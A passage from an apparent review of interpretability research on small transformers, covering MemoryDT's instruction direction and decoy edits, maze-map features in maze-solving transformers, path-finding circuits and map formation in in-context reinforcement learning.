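Two components would explain roughly 30% of the variance among eight unrelated vectors of similar length, because eight points vary along at most seven directions around their average. However, Bloom and Bailey picked these vectors for their strong similarities, so a high figure is much less surprising. The post also refers at one point to six vectors instead of eight, so the 60% may come from a slightly different set.

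The first component, which Bloom and Bailey call the instruction feature, separates keys from balls at all four positions. They also measured how strongly every other key and ball vector points along this direction and mapped the results on a 7 × 7 grid for each object. The vectors pointed along it to varying degrees at many of the squares where the agent might see the instruction, usually with similar strengths and opposite signs for keys and balls.

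This is generality across positions, the weakest of the four senses set out earlier. It is still a real finding, because the network had to learn it from 49 separate inputs for each object. However, the vectors seem to be organised by an object's role in the task rather than its type. For example, a key at (2,6) gives the instruction and a key at (1,2) is a target, and their vectors belong to different clusters.

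The second component is harder to interpret. It separates the starting view from the look back, but with opposite signs for keys and balls. This reading doesn't explain why the component hardly responds to objects at (4,3), which also belongs to a look back, or why it responds to objects at (3,4). PCA always returns directions at right angles, and Bloom and Bailey suspect that this prevented it from finding a second meaningful feature.

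### Two directions for the targets

For the target vectors, the first two components explained 83.69% of the variance. The first gives the layout as seen from the start, with objects at (1,2) and (5,2), and the second gives it as seen from the end of the corridor, with objects at (1,6) and (5,6). The post lists (1,2) and (5,2) for the second view too, but that must be a mistake, because four steps forward move an object from row 2 to row 6, and the post gives the correct positions elsewhere.

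The network uses one main direction for the instruction across several viewpoints but two separate directions for the target layout. This arrangement is closer to isotropic superposition. The similarities weakly suggested a more general target feature, and Bloom and Bailey suspect that longer training might have produced one. They tested only the instruction direction by intervention, so the evidence for the target directions comes only from the embedding.

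### Tricking the model with decoys

If the instruction direction represents the instruction, we should be able to reverse the instruction without changing the original object. Suppose for simplicity that a key in any instruction square adds +1 along the direction and a ball adds −1. A first frame with a key has a strength of +1. Adding decoy balls at (0,5) and (4,2), marked D in the diagram, gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, the same as a real ball instruction. Adding only one decoy gives 0, halfway between the values for a key and a ball.

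Bloom and Bailey tested this at the end of the corridor, after the agent had walked forward four times and had to choose between left and right. They edited only the first frame of the episode and compared five versions of it:

- the original frame
- the frame with the instruction really changed to the other object
- the original with one decoy of the opposite kind at (0,5)
- the original with one decoy of the opposite kind at (4,2)
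- the original with both decoys

(The post's list of edits has (2,4) instead of (4,2), but its other descriptions of the experiment all use (4,2).) They ran all five in eight settings, covering every combination of the two instructions, the two target layouts and requested returns of 0 and 0.892.

With LD for the logit difference, left minus right, the score was

(LD_edited − LD_original) / (LD_flipped − LD_original)

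The original frame therefore counts as 0, and the instruction that was actually changed counts as 1. This can be confused with the patching score introduced earlier, where the clean run counts as 1, because the post calls the original run "clean".

With both decoys, most scores were around 0.80 to 0.90, and the best was 0.92. Two objects that the agent never saw had most of the effect of actually changing the instruction. No frame like this occurred in training, and Bloom and Bailey chose the positions from their analysis of the vectors rather than by searching for edits that worked.

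They had expected the two decoys to do as well as a real change, but in the edited frames the decoys moved the strength along the instruction direction less than the real change did. If each decoy in the example above contributed −0.9, the total would be −0.8, and the shift would be 1.8 instead of 2, or 0.9 of the full effect.

Single decoys had much less regular effects. In about half of the settings, each decoy produced roughly half of the effect of both together, as the simple sum predicts. In some others, one decoy alone had almost no effect. The effect also depended on the decoy's position. When the instruction was a ball, the ball was the left-hand target and the requested return was 0, a key at (0,5) produced 0.43 of the combined effect, while a key at (4,2) produced only 0.03.

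This unevenness may still be consistent with a single instruction direction. One decoy leaves the strength along that direction near 0. If the logit difference changes steeply there, a small difference between two decoys can have a large effect on the output, which would explain why one decoy can have almost no effect while a pair works well. But if two frames had equal strength along the direction and still produced different turns, something else about the decoys would have to matter.

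Based on the decoy results alone, the network could be responding to the number of balls anywhere in the first frame. Adding decoys in squares where the instruction direction is weak would have been a useful control.

### Why the decoys work

The embedding uses the same vector for "ball at (4,2)" in every frame, even though a ball in that square is the instruction during a look back and would be an object near the far end of the corridor in the first frame. This did no harm in training because the agent never saw two instruction objects at once, so the network could add up the evidence from all the squares.

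Bloom and Bailey call the decoys adversaries, a term for inputs designed to fool a model. MemoryDT detects its instruction in a way that is easy to understand but also easy to exploit, and a network that ignored the decoys would probably need a more complicated mechanism. Bloom and Bailey take this as weak evidence that interpretability and robustness don't always go together, although some researchers have claimed that networks that are easier to interpret are also harder to fool.

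Wilkinson and Anley, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, report a related effect that arises because feature vectors in superposition overlap slightly. A network learns to handle the combinations of features in its training data, but an attacker can trigger a chosen feature with an unfamiliar combination whose vectors add up in that feature's direction. The decoys in MemoryDT also add up, but they overlap with the instruction direction because they carry the same meaning, not because unrelated features are packed together.

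The same arithmetic may be relevant to steering, in which researchers add a vector to a language model's activations to change what it writes. Adding the difference between two activations has worked better than adding just one. Bloom and Bailey suggest this might be because features point in opposite directions, so an added vector first has to cancel the feature already present. Changing MemoryDT's instruction from the key to the ball removes the key's vector and adds the ball's, while a decoy only adds a vector. They propose investigating this connection but don't test it in language models.

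### Changing the direction itself

Decoys change the first observation in other ways besides the instruction direction. In a further test, Bloom and Bailey therefore intervened on the direction directly. If u is the instruction direction with length 1, an edit that sets its strength to α has the form

O′ = O + (α − u·O) u

and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. They plotted the logit difference against the strength and compared the curves with those from the decoy experiment.

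The curves were very similar. Changing this one direction in the first frame is enough to produce the effect of the decoys, so the result can't depend on how many objects are in view. Bloom and Bailey conclude that the instruction feature entirely explains their decoy results. Showing that it explains them entirely would take one more experiment, in which the decoys are present but the strength along u is held at its original value. If the turn also stays the same, the decoys affect the output only through u.

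At a high requested return, changing the instruction from key to ball makes left more likely when the ball is the left-hand target, and right more likely when the key is the left-hand target, so the direction doesn't simply push the model towards "left" either.

Changing the requested return from success to failure reverses the effect again. If F is 1 when the user asks for failure and 0 otherwise, the model turns left roughly when A XOR B XOR F is 1. So the instruction direction supplies one of at least three inputs to the choice of turn.

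### The layout in which the choice does not reverse

Reversing the instruction direction does not reverse the model's preferred turn in one clear case, when the key is the left-hand target and the requested return is 0.892. Bloom and Bailey report this exception but do not explain it.

The look back probably explains the irregularity. In Bloom's earlier patching test, most likely run at a high requested return, the model preferred to turn right with either instruction. The preference was strong for the ball and narrow for the key, where the right turn begins the detour. If so, the representation of the instruction changes as it should, and the irregularity comes from how the rest of the network uses it.

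The curves also differed in shape. With a ball instruction, the ball as left-hand target and a return of 0.892, the logit difference roughly followed an S-curve. With a key instruction, the key as left-hand target and a return of 0, it looked closer to a straight line. Bloom and Bailey think this may mean the model uses different mechanisms in different settings. A single mechanism could also produce both shapes, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight and the settings may cover different parts of it.

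### A second model trained on the same episodes

The decoys also worked on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant with a different type of MLP layer, trained on the same recordings. Two decoys together had an effect closer to that of a real change than they had in MemoryDT, and in some cases their effect was larger than the real change's. As in MemoryDT, single decoys had uneven effects, and the key at (0,5) had a stronger effect than the key at (4,2) in the setting described above.

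Bloom and Bailey transferred only the edited observations to the second network, not the direction. The result shows that both networks treat an object at (0,5) or (4,2) as evidence about the instruction, but the second network may represent that evidence with a different direction and a different arrangement of vectors around it. Both networks learned from the same 24,000 episodes, in which an object in those squares always revealed the instruction, so the similarity may come from the episodes as much as from anything about transformers. A model trained on another agent's episodes, especially an agent that never looked back, would be a much harder test, because those episodes would do little to teach it about a ball at (4,2).

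All the tests also used one small map with four versions, so they don't show whether the instruction direction would persist in a new environment or task. Bloom said in the comments that the approach would stay mostly the same for larger models, but that researchers would know less about the training data. That is a serious limitation, since he and Bailey could interpret their clusters only because they knew every place from which the agent might see the instruction. They also doubt that their clustering method would work on a language model, where only the largest feature in each vector would determine its neighbours, and suggest probes or sparse autoencoders instead.

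### From the instruction to the turn

The instruction direction represents which object was in the starting room, an observation that the model's behaviour depends on. It isn't a plan, because the turn the model makes also depends on the target layout and the requested return. Bloom and Bailey treated the circuits between the embedding and the action as a black box, so their experiments don't show where the network combines these inputs.

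Like Bloom's patching test, these experiments also don't show whether MemoryDT carries "key" forward to the end of the corridor or an already chosen "left", and only the second would be a plan. Both possibilities fit every result above, because in both cases the choice depends on the instruction direction in the first frame.

A researcher could use the two target directions to test whether the model stores its turn at the start or relies on the targets in front of it. The test would reverse the target layout in the first frame only, leaving the instruction and all later frames unchanged. The model would then turn the other way if it had stored its turn at the start, and would turn as before if it relied on the targets in front of it.

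## The maze map inside transformers trained to write out paths

MemoryDT learned one small task with four versions, whereas maze-solving transformers get a new maze every time, written as text, and have to write out a path from start to goal. Researchers have found a map of the maze inside these networks and shown that editing it changes the path. They know much less about how the networks use the map to produce the path.

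### A maze as a list of connections

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues turned mazes into text with the maze-dataset software library. Every square has its own token, which stands for its coordinates. The text lists, in random order, each pair of neighbouring squares with an opening between them, and then gives the start, the goal and the shortest path.

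Here is a maze of only four squares, with lines for openings and # for a wall:

```
(1,2)  #  (1,3)
  |         |
(2,2) --- (2,3)
```

If the start is (1,2) and the goal is (1,3), the training text looks roughly like this:

```
(2,3) ↔ (1,3) ;  (1,2) ↔ (2,2) ;  (2,2) ↔ (2,3) ;
start (1,2)   goal (1,3)
path (1,2) (2,2) (2,3) (1,3)
```

Each connection takes four tokens: a square, a connector, another square and a semicolon. Walls aren't listed, so two neighbouring squares have a wall between them if their connection is missing from the list. A 6×6 maze with no loops and no cut-off squares has 35 of the 60 possible connections, so its list is 140 tokens long.

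The networks learn from these texts without reward. At test time, the researcher supplies everything up to the start of the path. The network then writes one square at a time, always choosing the token with the highest score, even if that step goes through a wall.

Before training, the embeddings for (1,2) and (1,3) were no more alike than those of any other two tokens. During training, the embeddings of nearby squares moved closer together, at least over short distances. This captures the shape of the grid, which is the same in every maze. The openings change from maze to maze, so the network has to work them out from the list each time.

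The usual way to look for such a map comes from work on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board. Non-linear probes could read the board from its activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that the probe's output showed a changed disc, and checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network encodes discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, and with those labels linear probes were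 over 99% accurate. Adding a single vector to the activations was then enough to edit the network's representation of the board.

### Reading a whole maze from one token

Ivanitskiy and colleagues focused on two networks, which they called jirpy and hallway. Jirpy has 12 layers and 9.6 million parameters, and it learned from mazes with forks. Hallway has 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters, and it learned from mazes without forks, so it mostly had to follow a corridor.

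On new 6×6 mazes with forks, jirpy wrote the exact shortest path 82.4% of the time, and its path ended at the goal 99.2% of the time. Only 84.0% of its paths avoided crossing walls, so at least 15% reached the goal by going through a wall. On 7×7 mazes with forks, fewer than a third of its paths were exactly right, but 98.4% still ended at the goal. Jirpy seems to have learned to end with the goal's token whether or not it has found a way there.

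Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for a map by training linear probes on the residual stream at a single position, the token that marks the start of the path. This token is the last in the prompt, so its activation can contain information from the whole list. Each side of each square had its own probe, which took the dot product of the activation with a learned direction and predicted a wall if the result was above 0.5.

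In jirpy, the probes were most accurate after layer 2 and became less accurate in later layers. Among the networks that solved mazes well and had a readable map, the best probes were more than 90% accurate, and most of these probes also peaked at layer 2. In networks that solved mazes poorly, probe accuracy never exceeded 80%.

Some of this accuracy is possible without looking at the network. A 6×6 maze has 144 sides to report, counting each inner side twice, once for each square it borders. The 24 outer sides are always walls, and in a maze without loops, 70 of the 120 inner sides are open. Reporting a wall on every outer side and an opening on every inner one would therefore score 65%. The probes did much better, although at 90% they would still get about 14 sides wrong.

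Ivanitskiy and colleagues also ran the probes on copies of jirpy saved during training. The map became clearer fastest when jirpy's performance on mazes improved most sharply. They compare this to grokking, in which a network's performance on new examples suddenly improves after long training. They call the evidence suggestive but incomplete, because a common cause could have improved both.

Hallway never formed a map that linear probes could read. The group's poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, concludes that a network trained only to follow paths doesn't need one. However, one of hallway's attention heads consistently attended to squares one open step away from the current square. A network can apparently find the next square of a corridor by looking up the current square in the list, without assembling the whole maze. Some networks in the wider set also solved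 mazes well, though the researchers found no linear map in them. These networks may have had no map, or they may have had one in a form the probes couldn't read, as with the black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping group, reports that attempts to edit the maze through the probes failed. The 2023 map could therefore have been an incidental feature.

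### Two networks with different ways of marking position

Spies and colleagues posted their paper in December 2024 and revised it the following March. They trained a large set of networks on mazes without loops and selected the best one for each of two ways of representing a token's position in the text. The two selected networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, each have six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

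Stan has a learned vector for every position and adds it to the embedding of the token there. Terry uses rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that determine the attention weights by an angle that depends on position. The weights then depend on how far apart two tokens are, and the encoding adds nothing to the residual stream. This difference affects both the form of Stan's map and the experiments Spies and colleagues could run on it.

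### How a connection gets to its semicolon

In both networks, attention heads in the first layer collect each connection at the semicolon that follows it. These heads attend mostly to the connection's two squares, which are one and three tokens before the semicolon. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's do this.

Stan's heads divide the maze's squares by colour, as on a chessboard. One head attends mostly to squares whose coordinates add up to an even number, and another to squares whose coordinates add up to an odd number. Neighbouring squares always have different colours, so every connection has one square for each of these two heads. A third head also attends mostly to odd squares, but often splits its attention between odd and even squares.

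If c and d are the two squares, the heads together add

Σ_h W_h (a_hc t_c + a_hd t_d)

to the residual stream at the semicolon. Here t_c and t_d are the squares' embeddings, a_hc and a_hd are the attention weights of head h, and W_h is the matrix that determines what the head copies. Connections that share a square, such as (1,2)–(1,3) and (1,2)–(2,2), will have about half of this sum in common. To recognise one particular connection, the network or a researcher needs a threshold between half a match and a full one.

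### One feature for Terry, two for Stan

Spies and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's residual stream just after the first layer. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features, four times the number of dimensions in the stream, and 20 to 30 of them were active on average. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions left the average prediction error unchanged to two decimal places. This test is more demanding for Stan than for Terry, whose average error isn't very sensitive to the activations at this layer. Overwriting them with zeros raised Stan's error from 6.35 to 8.61, but Terry's only from 8.18 to 8.52.

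Spies and colleagues then looked for the features for particular connections. They first compared mazes with and without a connection, but opening or closing a wall can also change the path, and many other features changed with it. They switched to decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. For each connection, they trained a tree on 10,000 examples to tell from the features at a semicolon whether that connection had just been listed.

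In Terry, the trees nearly always needed only one feature per connection. In Stan, they needed two, one specific to the connection and a generic one (number 1422) that appeared for every connection. A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same two-part code.

Two further checks linked these features to the attention heads. Stan's features pointed in nearly the same directions as the vectors its heads write, but only after Spies and colleagues subtracted 0.6 times the generic feature from the specific one. They chose 0.6 to make the match as close as possible, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. The second check was a patching experiment in which they replaced each head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples that lacked the connection, then measured the change in the connection's feature. In Stan, the same chessboard pattern appeared, with each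 head affecting the features for its own squares. In Terry, the heads also affected the features, but the features were not clearly divided among them.

Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan has two features because it doesn't fully separate the map from information about position. Stan's residual stream contains position vectors along with everything else, while Terry's contains none. The explanation fits this difference, but the researchers did not test it.

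The two-part code could explain why edits with a single probe direction failed. If s is the direction of the specific feature and g is the direction of the generic one, a probe trained to detect the connection will tend to find a mixture such as s + 0.5g. Adding this mixture to open a wall also changes the generic feature, which Stan uses for all the other connections, so the edit may damage the rest of the map.

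Another possible explanation would apply to Terry too. The 2023 probes read the maze at the start of the path, while the connection features are at the semicolons. If the failed edits changed only the token at the start of the path, later layers could still have read the original maze from the semicolons. Edits with probe directions on Terry would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Spies and colleagues don't report any.

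Networks can also organise a map in ways researchers wouldn't expect. The more recent *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* found that an eight-layer transformer trained on Sudoku solutions organises the board by rows, columns and boxes rather than cell by cell.

The maze representations in Stan and Terry are only partly alike. Both networks gather connections at the semicolons, but a vector that opens a wall in Terry has no exact counterpart in Stan. Networks trained on Othello may be more alike. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned highly similar board features.

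### Opening a wall by editing a feature

One published edit to Terry opens the wall between (1,2) and (1,3). The list of connections does not contain this pair, and feature 250, which represents it, is inactive.

1. The program runs the text through Terry's first layer. At every semicolon, the autoencoder converts the activation into feature strengths.
2. As a control, the program rebuilds the activations from unchanged feature strengths and runs the remaining layers. Terry writes the same path as before.
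3. The program then sets feature 250 at every semicolon to the highest value observed in a small sample of mazes, and rebuilds the activations again. It has to use other connections' semicolons because the missing connection has none of its own.
4. The remaining layers run on the edited activations, and Terry writes a different path, as if the two squares were connected.

In the four-square maze above, the same edit should change the path from (1,2) (2,2) (2,3) (1,3) to the shorter (1,2) (1,3). The text still describes a wall between (1,2) and (1,3), so the shorter path would have to come from the edited map.

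Spies and colleagues repeated such edits on 200 examples for each connection. They used only mazes the network had originally solved, and counted an edit as successful if the network then behaved as the edited maze required. They also tried the reverse edit, setting an active feature to zero to remove a connection. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them.

Setting every added feature to a fixed value of 10 was mostly less effective than setting it to its highest observed value. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), the highest value was about 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so 10 is far above Terry's normal range but within Stan's.

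### Why adding worked better than removing

All the removal edits failed in Stan, but these failures aren't evidence for or against the asymmetry. A removal test has to start with a maze that contains the connection to be removed. These mazes had one more connection than Stan could handle, so Stan failed on them before anyone changed a feature.

This limit comes from Stan's position vectors. A longer list puts tokens in positions where they never appeared during training, and Stan cannot compute suitable vectors for those positions. Of all the networks, only those with rotary encoding could solve any mazes with lists longer than those in training.

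In longer lists, Stan's attention heads also shift at about position 100 from attending one and three tokens back from the semicolon to attending five and seven tokens back, where the previous connection's squares are. Stan's training mazes included complete 5×5 mazes, whose 24 connections take up 96 tokens, so the shift may begin roughly where the longest training lists ended.

Adding a connection through the features avoids the problem because the text stays the same length. Stan then behaved as the edited maze required in 35% of cases, whereas it would have failed if the researchers had added the connection to the text. So the later layers could sometimes use a map with more connections than the network had seen in training. The 35% may understate how often they can, because the researchers turned on only the specific half of Stan's two-part code, at semicolons that belonged to other connections.

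The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes from Terry alone. Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. That would make sense, since it learned from lists of openings.

But adding and removing a connection also differ in strength. A real connection activates its feature at one semicolon, while an added one activates it at every semicolon (24 in a complete 5×5 maze). Removing a connection only turns off the feature where it was active. The tokens for the two squares remain in the list, and later layers may be able to recover the connection from them. A fairer comparison would add the feature at a single semicolon and, when removing a connection, also block later layers from reading the two squares.

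### What the edits show about the path

The successful edits show that the networks use their connection features, so the map is a world model in the sense used here. The edits provide less evidence about how the networks choose a route.

Opening a wall between (1,2) and (1,3) could change the path very locally. Once the path reaches (1,2), the feature might simply raise the score of (1,3) as the next token. That would be enough in the four-square maze, where the new opening is next to the start. In a larger maze, the shortest path might have to turn off at a fork several squares before the new opening. A network that turned off there would be responding to something several steps ahead. The published success rates combine these two kinds of maze.

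The network may also use more than one method. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, Othello-GPT often has the right legal moves at an earlier layer than it has the full board. They suggest that simpler rules may suffice when few squares are left. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves in these positions, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler rules. A maze transformer could similarly follow corridors by looking up the next connection and search only at forks. Jirpy's results are compatible with this, since its first choice of direction was right in 86.7% of mazes with forks, but it predicted a randomly chosen square of the path correctly 98.0% of the time.

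### Climbing back from the goal

The clearest account of how a transformer can find a path comes from a simpler task. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, and every node except the root has exactly one parent. The input lists the parent-to-child links in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and the transformer has to write the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

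Suppose the network is at node 1, the goal is node 5, and the links include 1→4, 1→7, 4→9 and 9→5. The network has to choose between nodes 4 and 7.

- The first layer copies each parent to the position of its child, much as Stan and Terry gather connections at semicolons. It also copies the goal, 5, to the last position in the text.
- The attention head in the second layer finds the link that ends in 5 and copies its parent, 9, to the last position.
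- The third layer does the same for 9 and finds 4.
- The parent of 4 is the current node, 1, so the next step is 4.

Starting from the goal avoids choosing between branches, because a node can have several children but only one parent. With six layers, the network can climb at most five links this way.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by causal scrubbing, a form of patching that swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the account is right. For example, they replaced the second layer's output with its output on another tree where the goal had the same parent. For paths of up to five links, the network kept almost all its performance.

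When the goal is further away, the network also climbs from other nodes, stores these partial paths at other positions in the text, and merges them at the end. If this fails, it checks which of the current node's children are dead ends.

A maze transformer could not use exactly this method. The list of connections doesn't mark squares as parents or children, so it doesn't show which of the squares next to the goal leads back to the start. Paths in a 6×6 maze can also be much longer than five steps.

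### Other ways to search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a faster method, learned by small transformers trained to find the next step towards a goal in networks of one-way links. For each node, the transformer stored the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. For example, if node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, then node 5 is reachable from node 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so if one layer gathers the single links, five more could cover 32 steps.

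This would be enough for almost any path in a 6×6 maze, but it would be harder for Stan and Terry to carry out. The transformers in that work could attend to the whole text from every position, whereas the maze transformers can attend only to earlier tokens, so a connection near the beginning of the shuffled list can't collect information from later ones.

The search method also depended on the training data. In randomly generated graphs, the goal was usually one or two steps away, and a transformer trained on these did badly when it had to look further ahead. A transformer trained on an equal mixture of distances up to 12 steps could also search 13 and 14 steps ahead, but no further. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and making the transformer bigger did not solve this.

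*Spectral Journey* (2025) found another method in a transformer trained to predict shortest paths. The transformer represents each link of the graph as a vector and uses the distances between these vectors to find the path, instead of climbing one level per layer. A network that measures distance this way could keep choosing whichever step takes it closer to the goal, without working out the rest of the route.

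Theoretical work can show that a method is possible without showing that a given network uses it. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs weights with which a transformer performs a random depth-first search, which follows one branch until it gets stuck and then backs up, but notes that the construction isn't unique. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses transformers that write out the path from the goal to the root before reversing it. Stan and Terry can't write out intermediate steps like this, so any backward search has to happen in their activations.

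The order in which a path appears does not reliably show how the model found it either. *TACIT* (2026) studied a transformer that gradually turns a picture of a maze into a picture of its solution. In all 20 mazes tested, the beginning, middle and end of the path appeared at the same time. *TACIT* treats this as decisive evidence against a step-by-step search, but the network could search step by step across its eight layers before any part of the path becomes visible.

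These methods differ in whether they involve a plan. At each step, the tree-climbing network finds nodes further along the path and uses them to choose the next one. This fits the earlier definition of a plan, even if the network repeats the climb for the next step. A network that only moves closer to the goal has no plan in this sense. Adding a connection to the map could change the path either network writes, because it would change both the available routes and the distances.

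## How a transformer builds a map of a gridworld it has never seen

The networks described so far received inputs that represented positions in a fixed way. A key in a given square always gave MemoryDT the same vector, and the maze transformers had one token for each coordinate, used for the same place in every maze. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained transformers in worlds where each square's appearance changes from one world to the next, so the network has to work out from its recent experience which square is where. They found that the network's activations come to reflect the layout of the world as experience accumulates, and that the network encodes the same position similarly in worlds that look different.

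### Learning to act from someone else's experience

The training method comes from *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). Each training example contains a query state, a label and a context, which is a set of recorded steps from one task. Each recorded step (s, a, s′, r) gives the state, action, next state and reward. The label a* is the best action in the query state, which researchers can compute because they know the whole task.

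If D_j is the first j steps of the context, training minimises

−Σ_j log M(a* | s_query, D_j)

where M is the probability the network gives to the right action. The sum covers every length of context, so the network has to make a good guess after three steps as well as after three hundred.

A decision transformer learns to predict the recorded agent's next action, whereas a DPT learns to predict the best action, regardless of which agent produced the context. The steps in a DPT's context can therefore come from random wandering.

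The loss also determines what an ideal network should do when it is still unsure which task it faces. The best possible prediction is an average over tasks:

P(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) π*_τ(a | s)

Here τ is a possible task, P(τ | D) is its probability given the context, and π*_τ is its best policy. If the context implies a 75% chance that the goal is to the left and a 25% chance that it is to the right, the network should give "left" a probability of 0.75. Lee and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, sampling actions from a DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws one task from P(τ | D) and follows that task's best policy. This explains how a DPT can explore without being trained to. When the context contains little experience, its sampled actions vary, and their results narrow down the task.

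A common test for such networks is Darkroom, a 10×10 grid with a hidden goal. In the version that *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) describes, the agent gets a reward of 1 only at the goal. Tasks differ only in where the goal is, and researchers train on 80 of the 100 possible goal squares and test on the other 20. Researchers have since applied the method well beyond gridworlds. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a DPT on hundreds of tasks from several domains and report clear gains on held-out tasks.

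### Worlds with unfamiliar squares

Fang and Rajan used two families of tasks inspired by rodent experiments. One is set in 5×5 gridworlds and the other in tree mazes, whose corridors fork and never rejoin. Both follow the DPT format, with exploratory steps as the context.

The network receives each square as a vector of 10 random numbers, which changes in every environment. The square in the middle of the grid might be (0.4, −1.1, …) in one environment and (−0.9, 0.2, …) in the next. Memorising the vectors from one environment would therefore not help the network in another.

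Within a world, squares near each other get similar vectors, just as the view in a real room changes only a little from one step to the next. The input therefore contains some information about the layout before the network processes it, which matters for the measurements below.

The networks have three layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. For each task family, Fang and Rajan trained networks from five random initialisations with two settings of dropout, a technique that switches off random activations during training. They then analysed the best network for each family, so the gridworld and tree-maze results come from two different networks.

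### One encounter with the reward

After a single encounter with the reward in its context, the network collected close to the maximum return. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms usually need far more experience, and Fang and Rajan included Q-learning baselines for comparison. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it makes the adjustment

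Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α sets the size of the adjustment and γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the agent walks from A to B to C and then to the reward. When it leaves A and B, the bracket is zero, because there is no reward yet and the estimates for the next square are also zero. Only the step from C to the reward changes an estimate, the one at C. A second pass over the same experience would change the estimate at B, and a third would change the one at A. With enough passes, Q-learning can learn to follow this route to the reward, but it learns nothing about a move the agent never tried.

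The comparison also favours the transformer because Q-learning starts every world from nothing, while the transformer has already trained on many worlds of the same kind. It can learn from them that a step right followed by a step left returns to the same square, and that every gridworld is five squares wide. A person who had explored hundreds of these grids would also need to find the reward only once. The result is good evidence that the transformer learns quickly on tasks like those it trained on, but it doesn't show that its learning algorithm would beat Q-learning if both had the same prior knowledge. A fairer comparison would give the baseline the layout of the grid, so that it only had to work out which square is which.

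Fang and Rajan also tested whether the network could take more direct routes than the ones in its context. It did so in over 60% of tests, compared with about 2% by chance. A network that could only retrace recorded paths would not find these shortcuts.

A network can find a shortcut without a map of the world. Suppose the context contains a route from the query square to the reward that goes right, right, up, left, up. The left move cancels one of the right moves, leaving one step right and two steps up. If nothing blocks the way, those three steps in any order are a shortcut. The network could find it by adding up the moves, without knowing where either square is in the grid or how other squares connect. Adding up moves would be harder if the two squares appeared on separate walks with no known connection between them.

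The goal in the test gridworlds was also always in one of two squares, so these tests don't measure how well the network would do with goals elsewhere.

### Comparing the activations with the real layout

Fang and Rajan used kernel alignment to test whether the network forms a map. This measure compares how similar the network's activations are for each pair of squares with how close those squares are in the environment. The score is high if the network represents neighbouring squares as similar and distant squares as different.

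Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the usual version of the measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). If K and L are the two tables and n is the number of squares,

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The matrix H subtracts the averages, so adding a constant to all the activations doesn't change the score. The symbol tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred tables, divided by the overall sizes of the tables. It lies between 0 and 1.

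A corridor of three squares is enough to see how it works. Give the squares the positions −1, 0 and 1, and fill each entry of the table with the product of two positions:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If the network encodes the squares as −2, 0 and 2 along some direction, every entry in its table is four times the matching entry in this one, and the score is 1. If it encodes them in the wrong order, with left at 0, middle at 1 and right at −1, the tables agree in only one non-zero entry and the score drops to 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25.

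A network with no map, which represents the three squares as equally different from one another, scores 2/√(2 × 4), or about 0.71. That is much higher than the score for the wrong order. Every square is similar to itself in both tables, and these diagonal entries raise the score. In a 5×5 grid whose table comes from the squares' coordinates in the same way, a network without a map would score about 0.29. Leaving out the centring wouldn't remove this problem.

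Murphy and colleagues show that the bias gets worse when the activations have many more dimensions than there are samples. An approximation they quote gives a score of about 0.95 for two unrelated sets of 512-number vectors for 25 squares. They recommend a corrected version of CKA, which removes the bias, along with a control that shuffles the samples. In a gridworld, that would mean assigning the activations to the wrong squares and recomputing the score. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that even the corrected version is biased if researchers record only some of the neurons. This affects brain recordings more than transformers, where all 512 numbers are available.

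So the score at any one moment is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the change in the score tells us more.

### The map grows with experience

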